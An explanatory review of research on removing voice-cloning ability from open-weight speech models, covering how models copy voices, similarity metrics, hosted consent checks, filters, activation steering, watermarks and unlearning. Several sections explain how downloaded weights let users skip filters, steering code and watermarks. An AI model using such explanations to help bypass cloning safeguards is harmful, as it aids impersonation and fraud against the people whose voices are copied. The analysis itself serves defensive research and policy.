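# Removing voice cloning from the weights of open audio models, and how well the removal lasts

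## How a speech model copies a voice, and how copying is measured

Voice cloning is the generation of new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Many current text-to-speech models can do it from a reference clip, a recording of the voice to imitate that is perhaps a few seconds long. Cloning from such a clip without training the model on that person's voice is called zero-shot cloning. Some developers keep these models on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 18 open cloning models, lists dubbing and accessibility tools among the uses of cloning, and impersonation and fraud among the risks.

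Those risks have led researchers to ask whether a developer can remove a model's ability to clone voices before publishing it, either for named people or for everybody, and whether the removal lasts when someone trains the model further. The answers depend a good deal on how the model reproduces a voice and how researchers decide that a copy has failed.

### From text to sound

A text-to-speech model usually works in two stages. One network generates a compact description of the sound, and a second, the decoder, turns that description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

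The description comes in two common forms. The older one is the mel spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each of a set of frequency bands, many times a second. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 80 bands and 100 time steps a second, so three seconds of speech became a grid of 24,000 numbers. A decoder that turns spectrograms into sound is called a vocoder. The newer form is a sequence of discrete codes from a neural codec, a network that compresses audio. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced the model VALL-E, used these codes instead of a spectrogram. The network then generates speech much as a language model generates text, by predicting the next code from the ones before it.

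The text determines which words the model speaks, but not how long each sound lasts or whose voice is used. Many systems use a separate duration predictor to set the length of each sound.

### Four ways to specify the voice

VALL-E copies a voice by continuing a reference clip. The model receives the clip's codes first and generates the codes that follow in the same voice, with no change to its parameters. According to the VALL-E paper, the output also keeps the clip's acoustic environment and the speaker's emotion.

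Voicebox, the model that much of the research on removing voices builds on, also copies a voice from a clip given as context, but it fills in missing audio, whereas VALL-E continues a sequence. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 50,000 hours of speech by hiding parts of recordings and having the model reconstruct them from the text and the surrounding audio. To clone a voice, a user supplies the reference clip as the surrounding audio, and the model generates the new sentence as the missing part.

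VoiceBox fills the gap using flow matching. Training blends the real spectrogram, x1, with a grid of random noise of the same size, x0, to give (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1, where t is between 0 and 1 (this omits a very small constant). The network receives this blend, the text and the surrounding audio, and learns to predict x1 − x0, the direction from noise to speech. To generate speech, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Without a clip, VoiceBox still produces speech, in a voice that varies with the starting noise.

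VoiceBox has no separate component that represents the speaker, so the voice passes through the same layers that handle the words. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading zero-shot models as highly entangled for this reason. This entanglement makes clean removal harder, because a change aimed at the voice can also damage the speech.

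Other models first reduce a recording to a speaker embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that describes the voice. The network that does this is called a speaker encoder. StyleTTS2 has one, called a style encoder, as well as a diffusion model that learns to generate the same kind of vector from noise and a decoder that turns the vector and text into speech. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to change how StyleTTS2 treats certain voices, and they could limit training to the diffusion model and leave the rest frozen.

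Some models accept both inputs. Qwen3-TTS Base, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, takes either a clip with its transcript or a speaker embedding alone. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues compared the two in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026). On clean audiobook recordings, the clip matched the speaker more closely, scoring 80.2 on their 100-point speaker score against 61.5 for the embedding. The embedding matched timing more closely on all four of their speech collections. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that accepts both inputs. Its embedding, a list of 192 numbers, scored higher on speaker similarity than the raw clip.

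These results conflict, and the models and measures differ too much for either result to settle whether a raw clip or an embedding copies a voice better. The ZONOS3-Mini result may also partly reflect the measure, because speaker similarity is computed by comparing embeddings, which could favor an embedding as the input. It is clearer that a raw clip carries prosody (rhythm and intonation) and recording conditions, which an embedding mostly leaves out.

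Instead of using clips, a developer can give the model a table of voices. Each row is a list of numbers that the model learned during training, and the user picks a row by name. The settings in *Neural voice cloning with a few low-quality samples* (2020) for a multi-speaker version of the model Deep Voice 3 allow for 1,151 speakers with 256 numbers each. That makes a table of about 295,000 numbers, which is tiny compared with the rest of a modern network. A fixed-voice model comes with a set list of voices and no documented way to add one from a clip. The table limits which voices a user can request, but the rest of the network might still be able to produce others if given a suitable new row.

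The last way to copy a voice is to train the model further on recordings of one person. Jin and colleagues call this speaker adaptation and distinguish it from zero-shot cloning, which involves no training on the target speaker. After adaptation, the model's parameters encode the voice, so the user no longer has to supply a clip. In principle, adaptation works even on a model that can't take a clip as input.

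### Why the voice need not be in the training data

A model trained on a single speaker doesn't need to separate that person's voice from speech in general. When a model is trained on thousands of speakers, the same sentence has thousands of correct renderings, and only the clip or embedding identifies which one is wanted. Training error falls fastest if the model learns a general rule that connects features of the clip (pitch, timbre, accent) to features of the output. The model can then apply that rule to a new speaker, whose voice is another combination of familiar features.

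Jia, Zhang and colleagues gave early evidence for this account in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They trained a speaker encoder to tell people apart, then fed its embeddings to a speech model. The system could speak in the voices of people absent from its training data, and it generalised best when the encoder was trained on a large and diverse set of speakers. When given random embeddings, the model produced plausible voices unlike any in the training set, which is hard to explain if the network had merely stored individual voices.

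The most direct test comes from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, who trained VoiceBox on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people, then trained a second model from scratch without ten of those people. On a similarity scale where two real recordings of one person average 0.66, clones of the ten scored 0.708 with the first model and 0.687 with the second. Deleting someone's recordings from the training data therefore does almost nothing to prevent a model from cloning their voice. A removal has to change the model's general ability to copy voices, or how it responds to a particular voice.

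The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes training on over 5 million hours of speech, about a hundred times as much as the earlier VoiceBox used. The clip can still be short. Jin and colleagues found that similarity rises steeply as the clip grows from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, and that longer clips add little. Some models, including StyleTTS2, improved little even with long clips.

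### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

The parameters of a network, also called its weights, are the numbers it uses to multiply and add its inputs, mostly arranged in large grids called matrices. Training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce an error. Fine-tuning continues training from a finished model, usually with far less data, and can change all the weights or only some of them. A low-rank adapter is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. It leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it, giving W + B·A, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds about 1.05 million numbers. With B at 1,024 by 8 and A at 8 by 1,024, the correction holds 16,384, or 1.6 percent as many. People can share an adapter as a small separate file or permanently add it to W. Fine-tuning, with or without an adapter, needs only the weights and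 some recordings, so the publisher of an open-weight model cannot control it.

### Measuring the copy

To test a removal, researchers divide people into forget speakers, whom the model should no longer imitate, and retained speakers, whom it should still imitate. They then score the model's attempts to clone voices from both groups.

The main score is speaker similarity (SIM). A speaker encoder, usually one outside the model under test, turns the reference clip and the generated speech into embeddings a and b, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between them:

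SIM = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common. A SIM of, say, 0.4 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of real recordings.

Kim and colleagues measured this in 2025 on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, using 100 pairs of recordings by the same person and 100 by different people. In the 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues repeated the measurement with 200 pairs and the same encoder. They reported the ends of the whiskers in a box plot, which conventionally exclude outliers.

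| SIM between real recordings | Same speaker | Different speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average (2025) | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Lower and upper quartile (2025) | 0.57 and 0.76 | 0.02 and 0.17 |
| Ends of the whiskers (2026) | 0.46 and 0.90 | −0.05 and 0.32 |

The 2026 paper derives two limits from the last row. If clones of a forget speaker average above 0.32, the removal has failed for that speaker. If clones of the retained speakers average below 0.46, the model has lost too much of its ability to clone them.

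Both limits are lenient because they compare an average with the extreme end of the range of scores for single pairs. A forget speaker with an average of 0.30 would pass, even though different people typically score 0.09 and some of that speaker's clones would very likely score above 0.32. A retained average of 0.47 would also pass, even though the typical clone would be only about as similar to its target as the least similar recordings of one person are to each other. The quartiles make a stricter test. The calibration is based on clean read English and may not hold for telephone audio or other languages.

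SIM has to go together with word error rate (WER), because noise does not resemble anyone either. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and WER counts the words it got wrong (S), missed (D) or added (I), relative to the N words of the intended text:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give an error rate of 20 percent. The recogniser makes mistakes of its own, so even real recordings have an error rate above zero. In the 2025 tests, it was 2.2 to 2.5 percent.

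SIM and WER need to be read together. For one forget speaker in the 2026 paper, VoiceBox's clones had a SIM of 0.721 before any change, well inside the same-speaker range. After Kim and colleagues trained the model to forget the voice, SIM fell to 0.162, which is ordinary for two different people and far below 0.32. Average SIM for retained speakers slipped from 0.649 to 0.602, still within the same-speaker quartiles. WER on the forget speaker's prompts was 2.6 percent, so the model still spoke clearly, but in a different voice. On SIM alone, one of the weaker methods in the 2025 paper looks just as good, at 0.179 for forget speakers, but its WER rose to 47.2 percent because the model had learned to output noise.

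The 0.721 in that example looks odd because it means the clones resembled the clip more than another real recording of the same person typically would. Human listeners in 2025 also rated clones as closer to the clip, giving VoiceBox's clones of retained speakers 4.47 out of 5 and real recordings of the same people 3.70. They had been told to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the voice, and a model that works from a clip copies those too. Part of a clone's SIM score is therefore probably due to the room and the microphone.

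A SIM value also depends on the encoder that produced it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used a different speaker-verification model, which by default treats two recordings as the same person only above 0.86. On its scale, the clones of an unaltered StyleTTS2 scored about 0.9 against their reference clips and averaged 0.68 against the other people in a group of 15 forget speakers. A score of 0.68 is therefore typical of two different people on this scale, but would be a good match for the same person on the scale of the two VoiceBox papers. Applying the limits of 0.32 and 0.46 here would fail a model that answered every forget speaker with a stranger's voice, and pass one that had lost the voices of all its retained speakers. Both encoders derive from the same speech model, WavLM, so scores from two WavLM-based encoders are not necessarily comparable.

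Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on the order of the scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of a retained speaker has a higher SIM than a randomly chosen clone of a forget speaker. If three retained clones score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and three forget clones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the retained clone scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so AUC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means that the two groups are indistinguishable, and 1.0 means that they do not overlap. Unaltered StyleTTS2 had an AUC of 0.46 with 15 forget speakers, which is close to chance, as expected before any removal.

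Rescaling the similarity scores doesn't change AUC, which makes it safer than raw SIM for comparisons across papers, although two encoders can still rank the same clips differently. However, AUC doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If every retained clone scored 0.70 and every forget clone 0.69, AUC would be a perfect 1.0 even though the removal was worthless.

None of these measures shows whether a clone would convince a person. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners a real recording and a synthetic version of the same sentence and asked which was real. On recordings of meetings, F5-TTS had the best speaker score of the systems tested, yet listeners took its output for the real recording in only 1 percent of rounds. For Qwen3-TTS, which had a lower speaker score, the figure was 27 to 36 percent, depending on the input. The test had only three listeners, and they judged which clip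 was real, not who was speaking. Still, a gap that wide means a high SIM can go with speech that fools almost nobody, and a moderate SIM is weak evidence of safety.

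## Why hosted safeguards do not protect downloaded weights

A company that runs a speech model on its own servers can restrict voice cloning without changing the model. It decides who may upload a reference clip, whether the clip reaches the model, and whether the generated speech reaches the customer. These controls are separate programs on the company's machines, so a person who downloads an open-weight model does not get them. Even if the developer supplied them, that person could run the model without them.

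### Consent checks and accounts

The AI developer xAI lets customers clone a voice from about a minute of speech. It launched the feature on 30 April 2026, according to Enterprise DNA's *xAI Launches Voice Cloning API and Grok 4.3 at 40% Off*. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes a two-stage check. First, the speaker reads a phrase aloud, and a speech recogniser transcribes it and matches it to the expected words. The software then compares speaker embeddings from this reading and the full recording to confirm that they belong to one person. xAI claims that customers therefore can't clone someone else's voice, or any voice from an existing recording, but it gives no error rates. A match also doesn't prove that a live person made either recording, so the check needs a way to detect a synthetic reading, and xAI doesn't describe one.

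OpenAI works in a similar way but limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who may create at most 20 such voices per organisation. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it. OpenAI rejects the recording if the wording differs or the voice doesn't match the sample. Customers cannot create voices under an arrangement in which OpenAI retains none of their data, so the company presumably has a record to consult after a complaint. If OpenAI revokes a voice, requests that use it fail. OpenAI also lets any customer create a voice from a written description. This requires no consent recording, and OpenAI relies instead on a rule against asking for imitations of named people.

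Hosted services also restrict access. xAI limits *Custom Voices* to the United States, except Illinois, according to its developer documentation. Mistral requires a key from a registered account for every request, according to its developer guide, *Voice*. Its terms also forbid customers to clone a voice without explicit consent. Google's Gemini service has a comparable feature, *Voice replication*.

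A host can also check generated speech by comparing the speaker embedding of each recording with that of the voice the customer is entitled to use, and cutting the speech off if the two diverge. This would catch cases that a check on uploads misses, such as a conversational model that starts speaking in the user's own voice. In its current guide to custom voices, OpenAI describes checks on the recordings that customers upload but none on the generated speech.

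All of these measures depend on the provider running the model. A consent check is server code that passes the clip to the model only if the voices match. The model accepts any clip, so a person who runs downloaded weights can supply one directly and play the output without comparing it with anything. The developer has no log of their requests, no account to close and no way to exclude a region. A licence can still forbid impersonation, but to enforce this the developer has to learn of the violation, identify the person and take legal action, whereas a host can refuse the request.

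### Blocking the voices on a list

Consent checks admit only people who have agreed. A host could instead admit everyone except people who have objected, which is closer to making a model forget named speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues built such a filter for StyleTTS2 as a baseline to compare with their changes to the weights. It computes an embedding of the incoming clip and compares it with every recording of the speakers to be forgotten. If any similarity score exceeds the default threshold of 0.86, the filter replaces the clip with a recording of a retained speaker. They also tested a hypothetical filter that always identifies the speaker correctly.

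With one forget speaker, taken from the model's training data, the results were:

| System | SIM, retained speakers | SIM, forget speaker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered StyleTTS2 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Filter with threshold 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Perfect filter | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The unaltered model and the real filter both have an AUC near 0.5. The unaltered model clones everybody, while the filter replaced so many clips that it cloned practically nobody, and even retained speakers got a stranger's voice. Word error rate stayed below 3 percent, so the output was clear speech in the wrong voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that the filter gives little privacy benefit, but it lowered the forget speaker's score to 0.63, exactly as the perfect filter did, and its failure was that it didn't clone the retained speakers.

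The number of comparisons probably explains much of this. Suppose that a stranger's clip has a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold against any single recording on the list. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match among n recordings would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 100 recordings. Real comparisons are not independent, since many of them involve the same speaker, but false matches still accumulate as the list grows. In the test with 15 forget speakers, clones from the unaltered model scored well under the threshold against the average other person on the list, but their closest match among those people averaged 0.91.

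A higher threshold would presumably spare more retained speakers and let more forget speakers through. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried only the default, so their result doesn't show how good a tuned filter could be. The perfect filter gives a better idea of what a host might gain from knowing its customers. Its AUC was still 0.91 with 100 forget speakers, compared with 0.64 for their best change to the weights. A consent check like xAI's also avoids accumulating false matches, because it compares a recording with one known speaker instead of a whole list.

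A hosted filter could therefore work much better for that many people than anything researchers have done to the weights of StyleTTS2. But as Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out, anyone with direct access to the model can bypass the filter.

### Steering the model while it speaks

TruS, a method from a group at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, works inside the network but does not change its weights. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied it to F5-TTS, an open-weight model that generates speech from noise in many small steps. At each step, every layer of the network passes intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next layer, and TruS alters some of them.

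The preparation consists of running the model on clips of 30 retained speakers and averaging their activations, separately for each layer and step. The average, P, stands for a typical voice. When a forget speaker's clip arrives, TruS takes the activations X that it produces and computes the direction in which they differ from the average, scaled to length 1:

S = (X − P) / |X − P|

It then subtracts the part of X that lies along this direction:

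X′ = X − α (X · S) S

With α = 1, the subtraction would remove that part entirely. Lee and colleagues used 1.2, which overshoots slightly. For example, if X were (3, 4) and S were (1, 0), X′ would be (−0.6, 4). The first number, which distinguishes this speaker, changes sign, and the second stays the same.

TruS does this only in some layers and at some steps, to preserve the words and intonation. It skips layers where the speaker's activations are unusually close to the average, since those layers presumably carry less of the voice. In the remaining layers, it acts only at steps where the similarity is below that layer's mean.

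The method needs one recording of the person and no training. One weight-changing method that Lee and colleagues ran for comparison took 430 hours on two graphics processors. For ten forget speakers from the model's training data, SIM fell from 0.657 to 0.477 and word error rate hardly changed. For ten speakers outside the training data, SIM fell from 0.668 to 0.488 and word error rate rose from 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

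These are modest reductions. Lee and colleagues follow the evaluation in the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, so their scores are probably on a similar scale to the VoiceBox ones. If so, 0.477 is far above the 0.32 limit for a successful removal, and also above 0.46, the bottom of the same-speaker range. Steering every layer lowered the score only to 0.462. Lee and colleagues got 0.477 by averaging over 30 retained speakers. When they averaged over 10 or 50 instead, the same forget speakers scored higher, at 0.535 and 0.525.

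A further test, on recordings of acted emotions, supports the claim that TruS preserves other qualities of speech. A measure of emotional similarity fell from 0.732 to 0.723. But the unaltered model had a SIM of only 0.217 on those recordings, so there was little voice copying to suppress.

TruS also needs a way to detect when a requested voice belongs to someone who has opted out. Lee and colleagues propose keeping a pool of speaker embeddings from these people, which has the same matching problem as the filter. For retained speakers they report the original model's scores, reasoning that steering is off for them. This assumes that the system never mistakes a retained speaker for someone in the pool.

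Even a much stronger version of TruS would not protect a published model. The steering is a few lines of code that run between the layers, and the downloadable file contains the original F5-TTS. Anyone who runs that file without the steering code gets the original similarity, with no retraining. The steering direction changes with the person and the generation step, so a developer can't simply write it into the weights before publishing them.

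### Watermarks and fingerprints

An audio watermark is a signal hidden in generated speech that software can detect later. Lee and colleagues note that it helps verify or trace a recording afterwards but offers no protection during a fraudulent call. It also usually depends on the host. If the provider adds the watermark as a separate step after generation, a person running the weights can skip that step. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *TTS-Guard* about leaked models, whose new output carries no watermark.

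Some researchers instead build the watermark into the vocoder's weights. The watermark is then harder to leave out by accident, but a person who controls the whole system could replace the vocoder. Even an intact watermark would label the clone without preventing it.

Yue and colleagues propose a fingerprint that identifies the model rather than the recording. The owner prepares a special clip that makes the protected model, and copies derived from it, generate speech in the voice of a different, pre-chosen speaker. On five speech systems this worked in 96.4 percent of queries, with false positives in 5.8 percent. The fingerprint weakened but survived after fine-tuning and other alterations to the weights. It is one of the few safeguards here that still work once someone else has the model file, but it is designed to prove that a commercial service is running someone else's model and does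 not protect the person whose voice the service copies.

People can also protect their own recordings without a host's cooperation, by adding faint noise that misleads a speaker encoder. According to Yue and colleagues, a recent purification method largely neutralises such noise. Adding noise also can't protect recordings that are already in circulation.

### Between hosting and publishing

As an intermediate option, developers can offer a speech generator only through their own service. Mistral's latest release, Voxtral 3 (October 2026), consists of three transcription models and one that generates speech with preset or cloned voices. Bartlett (2026) reported in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that the speech generator was available only through Mistral's service, with no files to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

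The first part of that report conflicts with Mistral's launch announcement, *Voxtral 3*, in which the company offers the family either through its servers in the European Union or for "self-deployment on your own infrastructure". Both accounts could be accurate about public downloads, since a company can supply private copies to customers without posting the files for everyone. "Hosted only" is still too strong a description of Voxtral 3, though the announcement covers the family as a whole and doesn't settle the terms for the speech generator.

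Customers who run a model themselves take over most of the controls. Mistral presents this as an advantage, telling organisations that they can decide where their audio is processed and whether anyone retains it. But a provider that never receives the audio cannot check for consent or impersonation, so it has to rely on its contract and the customer's conduct. Private copies can also leak. Yue and colleagues describe an underground market in which people fine-tune proprietary speech models and resell them as new commercial voices.

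Full publication is even harder to reverse. Mistral released the weights of *Voxtral TTS* in March 2026 under a licence that excludes commercial use. It deprecated the model on 31 October and directs new users to Voxtral 3. Mistral can eventually switch off the older model on its own servers, but downloaded copies will keep working.

### Whether removal matters when other models can clone

Lertpetchpun and colleagues give two examples of harm from synthetic voices: a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that encouraged voters to skip New Hampshire's Democratic primary, and a scam call to a mother in the United States from a supposedly kidnapped daughter. They also cite *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which supports the claim that listeners struggle to tell generated speech from real recordings. In a small listening test by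 Baroudi and colleagues, how well listeners could do this varied a good deal between models. The two calls show that people use synthetic voices to deceive, but not how common such fraud is or how much of it involves downloaded models. They therefore can't show how much harm would be prevented by removing voice cloning from one model.

One objection is that removing voice cloning from one model would prevent no impersonations, because an impersonator can download a different model. Good alternatives exist. The AI company Zyphra says its ZONOS2 model excels at high-fidelity voice cloning, and it has put the weights on Hugging Face. Bartlett lists a small version of Qwen3-TTS Base that clones voices in ten languages. Its weights take up 2.5 GB, its licence permits commercial use, and a compressed version from an outside developer runs without a graphics card. Yue and colleagues call high-quality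 cloning "a widely available capability".

At present, removing voice cloning from a model adds real effort for an impersonator only if that model has some advantage that the alternatives lack, because the impersonator can use the easiest model available. If restoring cloning in one model took a week and another model cloned voices straight after download, the removal would add no more than the time needed to choose the second model. Language coverage is a plausible advantage. Mistral lists more than 35 languages for its new speech generator, against ten for the small Qwen model, so an open-weight release with that range could make cloning practical for speakers whom the existing models serve badly.

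The case for removing voice cloning is stronger for future models, because nobody can recall ZONOS2 or Qwen3-TTS, and removal cannot make impersonation harder than it already is with those models. A later model might copy a voice from a shorter or noisier clip, or sound convincing over a telephone where current ones do not. Withholding that improvement would matter even though older cloners remain available. The benefit would last only until another developer published an equally good model with cloning intact, so several developers would need to remove it. The removal would also have to survive retraining.

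A developer may also have a duty that doesn't depend on the total amount of fraud. If someone asks a company to stop its model from imitating them, it is a poor answer to say that other models can do the same, because the complaint is about that company's product. This supports removing named people on request more clearly than it supports removing cloning for everyone. To be honest with the person, the company would also have to explain how little the removal covers, so that they don't believe their voice is safe when other models can still copy it from the same clip.

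Removing voice cloning also harms legitimate users. xAI lists personalised voices for people who have lost the ability to speak among the uses of voice cloning, and Lee and colleagues argue that prohibiting voice generation altogether would undermine a technology critical for accessibility. If impersonators can easily switch to another model, many legitimate users can too, and the removal does them little harm. If the altered model is much better than the alternatives, removing voice cloning from it prevents more abuse but also deprives more people of something useful.

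People who can still speak can read xAI's phrase aloud and use its hosted service, but people who have already lost their speech cannot. They may have only old recordings, which xAI says its service will not clone. An open-weight model that works from any clip may be their most practical option, and removing its ability to clone any voice would take that option away. Blocking cloning only for named people who asked for it would preserve the option, except for someone who opted out and later lost their own voice.

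## What counts as removing voice cloning from the weights

A developer who wants to remove voice cloning from a model could have any of four aims. The narrowest is data deletion, which removes the influence of one person's recordings so that the weights resemble those of a model that never trained on them. The developer might instead want to stop the model from imitating a named person, whether or not it trained on that person's voice. A broader aim is to stop it from imitating anyone outside an approved list, such as actors who have licensed their voices. The most demanding is to stop other people from retraining the published model to imitate someone.

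Each aim needs its own test. A researcher can check data deletion by comparing the altered model with one trained without the recordings. Checking that the model can't imitate a named person means giving it clips of that person and measuring SIM. If the model should clone only voices on an approved list, the researcher tests it with clips from many people who are not on it. The only way to test resistance to retraining is to try to retrain the model.

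A low SIM is also not quite enough to protect a named person. In 2025, Kim and colleagues gave the example of a model that learns to shift the pitch of a forget speaker's voice. The output would sound like someone else, but a user could recover the original voice by shifting the pitch back. They therefore wanted the replacement voice to vary at random.

### Deleting recordings does not delete the voice

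Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The field began with data deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the interest to the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but lawyers still dispute that. A company can't delete one person's recordings from a model the way it deletes a row from a database, because nobody can identify the parameters that hold them.

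The surest method is exact retraining, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch without the recordings. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for large models. According to Bogen and colleagues, some cheaper methods give the same guarantee by organising the original training so that less of it has to be repeated. These methods can't help with an existing model that was trained in the usual way. Other methods adjust the finished weights and provably produce a model similar to a retrained one, but nearly all of them are for classifiers and other non-generative models.

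Exact retraining deletes data completely, so the 2025 experiment in which Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox without ten people's recordings shows how far data deletion can prevent cloning. They also tried a baseline that needs less compute, in which they trained the finished model for another 145,000 steps on everyone except the ten, with no training objective for forgetting. Lee and colleagues ran the same baseline on F5-TTS, excluding their own set of ten speakers, and it took 52 hours on two graphics processors.

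| Model | SIM, forget speakers | SIM, retained speakers | WER, forget speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, unaltered | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| VoiceBox, retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 |
| VoiceBox, trained further on the others | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3 |
| F5-TTS, unaltered | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.4 |
| F5-TTS, trained further on the others | 0.656 | 0.654 | 3.1 |

Neither baseline protected the forget speakers. Exact retraining lowered the score of VoiceBox's ten forget speakers by only 0.021, and the score of the retained test speakers, whom neither model had trained on, by 0.006. Being in the training data may therefore account for about 0.015 of the ten speakers' score, though that difference could also be chance variation between training runs. Further training of F5-TTS barely changed the forget speakers' score and lowered the retained speakers' score by 0.024.

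Image models can also reproduce things that were deliberately left out of their training data. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included photographs people had taken at Disney World. A voice-cloning model doesn't need the target's voice in its training data at all, because the user supplies it in the reference clip.

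Whether a speaker was in the training data may still matter a little. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried four ways of changing StyleTTS2's weights, first on people from its training data and then on people outside it. With 15 forget speakers, all four methods separated forget speakers from retained speakers better when the forget speakers weren't in the training data, by 0.01 to 0.11 AUC. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may come from differences between their voices. At most, this suggests that deleting someone's recordings from the training data makes their voice easier to block.

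A developer can also block a voice that the model was never trained on. Teacher-Guided Unlearning, a method from the 2025 paper, trains the model to respond to clips of the speaker to be blocked in random voices. It lowered VoiceBox's SIM for such a speaker from 0.678 to 0.186, but Kim and colleagues had to train the model on that speaker's recordings to do it. With this method, a request to delete every trace of someone's recordings therefore conflicts with a request to block their voice.

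### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the effects of specific training data from suppressing specific content in a model's output. On their account, removal usually means retraining the model without that data. They class most of what developers do to a finished generative model as suppression, whether the developer changes the weights or puts a filter around the model, and they think this resembles alignment more than unlearning.

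For an open-weight model, a definition of suppression that covers both filters and changes to the weights is too broad, because a change to the weights comes with the download and a filter need not. It is more useful to classify methods by what they leave in the weights. Suppression, in this narrower sense, stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves most of what produces it in the weights. Removal takes out enough that someone would have to teach the model the ability again.

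By this test, the changes to StyleTTS2 are suppression. Lertpetchpun and colleagues describe their goal as "capability erasure", but they retrained only the diffusion model. The style encoder and the decoder, which are the two ends of the cloning process, still have their original weights, however low the SIM. VoiceBox has no such boundary between components, so researchers have to use its behaviour to judge what remains.

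*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) changes how a speech recogniser represents speakers internally. It relies on the observation that one person's recordings tend to form a compact cluster among the network's embeddings. The method estimates the centre of the cluster for each speaker to be forgotten, then retrains the encoder to push that speaker's recordings away from it, while trying to preserve the information needed for transcription. If the recordings scatter widely enough, later layers have little information left to identify the speaker. Changing the embeddings is closer to removal than training a model to give a different final answer.

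The approach would be harder to apply to voice cloning. A recogniser can work without information about who is speaking, so that information can be removed. A cloning model that still has to imitate retained speakers would need to treat one person as an exception, scattering that person's recordings while keeping everyone else's together.

Suppression can be enough when a company controls access. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the European Union's Court of Justice held that Google should hide certain search results from users in member states, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. This works because people can reach Google's index only through Google. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people get their own copies, and the developer no longer controls access to them.

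### Whether the model must still recognise the person

There is a general argument that blocking a named person leaves information about that person in the weights:

1. The altered model answers a forget speaker's clips in another voice, and a retained speaker's clips in that speaker's own voice.
2. The weights are the same both times, and so is the text if the tester chooses, so the result must depend on a difference between the clips.
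3. The difference appears in new recordings of the forget speaker and is absent from recordings of people who sound similar, so it must be the person's voice or something that regularly accompanies it.
4. The weights must therefore still be able to distinguish this person from others.

"Recognise" here means only that the network responds differently to one person's clips. The first premise is a measured result from the 2025 paper, in which VoiceBox's clones scored 0.169 for forget speakers and 0.631 for retained speakers after Teacher-Guided Unlearning. The second premise follows from how a network computes its output, because random starting noise can't produce a consistent gap between two groups of people.

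The third premise is the one that could be false, and the 2025 paper contains two partial tests of it. Kim and colleagues held back about five minutes of each forget speaker's audio and tested the altered model on these recordings, which it had not trained on. But they came from the same audiobook collection as the training recordings, so the model may have responded partly to a familiar microphone or room. If it did, it might still clone the same person's voice from a telephone recording.

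Kim and colleagues also tested clips from retained speakers who sound like a forget speaker, choosing those with a SIM above 0.40 to some forget speaker's recording, which is unusually high for two different people. The altered model's clones from these clips averaged 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model. Across all the retained clips, resemblance to a forget speaker had a correlation of 0.14 with clone quality. A model that failed to distinguish the two groups would have shown a strong negative correlation. The test is weaker evidence about very close matches, such as siblings, because 0.40 is still well below the typical score for two recordings of one person.

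These results also count against the explanation that the model can no longer produce voices of a certain kind. That would lower a forget speaker's score with no recognition involved, but it would also lower the scores of people with similar voices, and in VoiceBox those scores hardly fell. The explanation may be partly right for StyleTTS2. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried to suppress 100 people's voices, SIM for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to between 0.78 and 0.83, so some of the change was probably general damage to the model.

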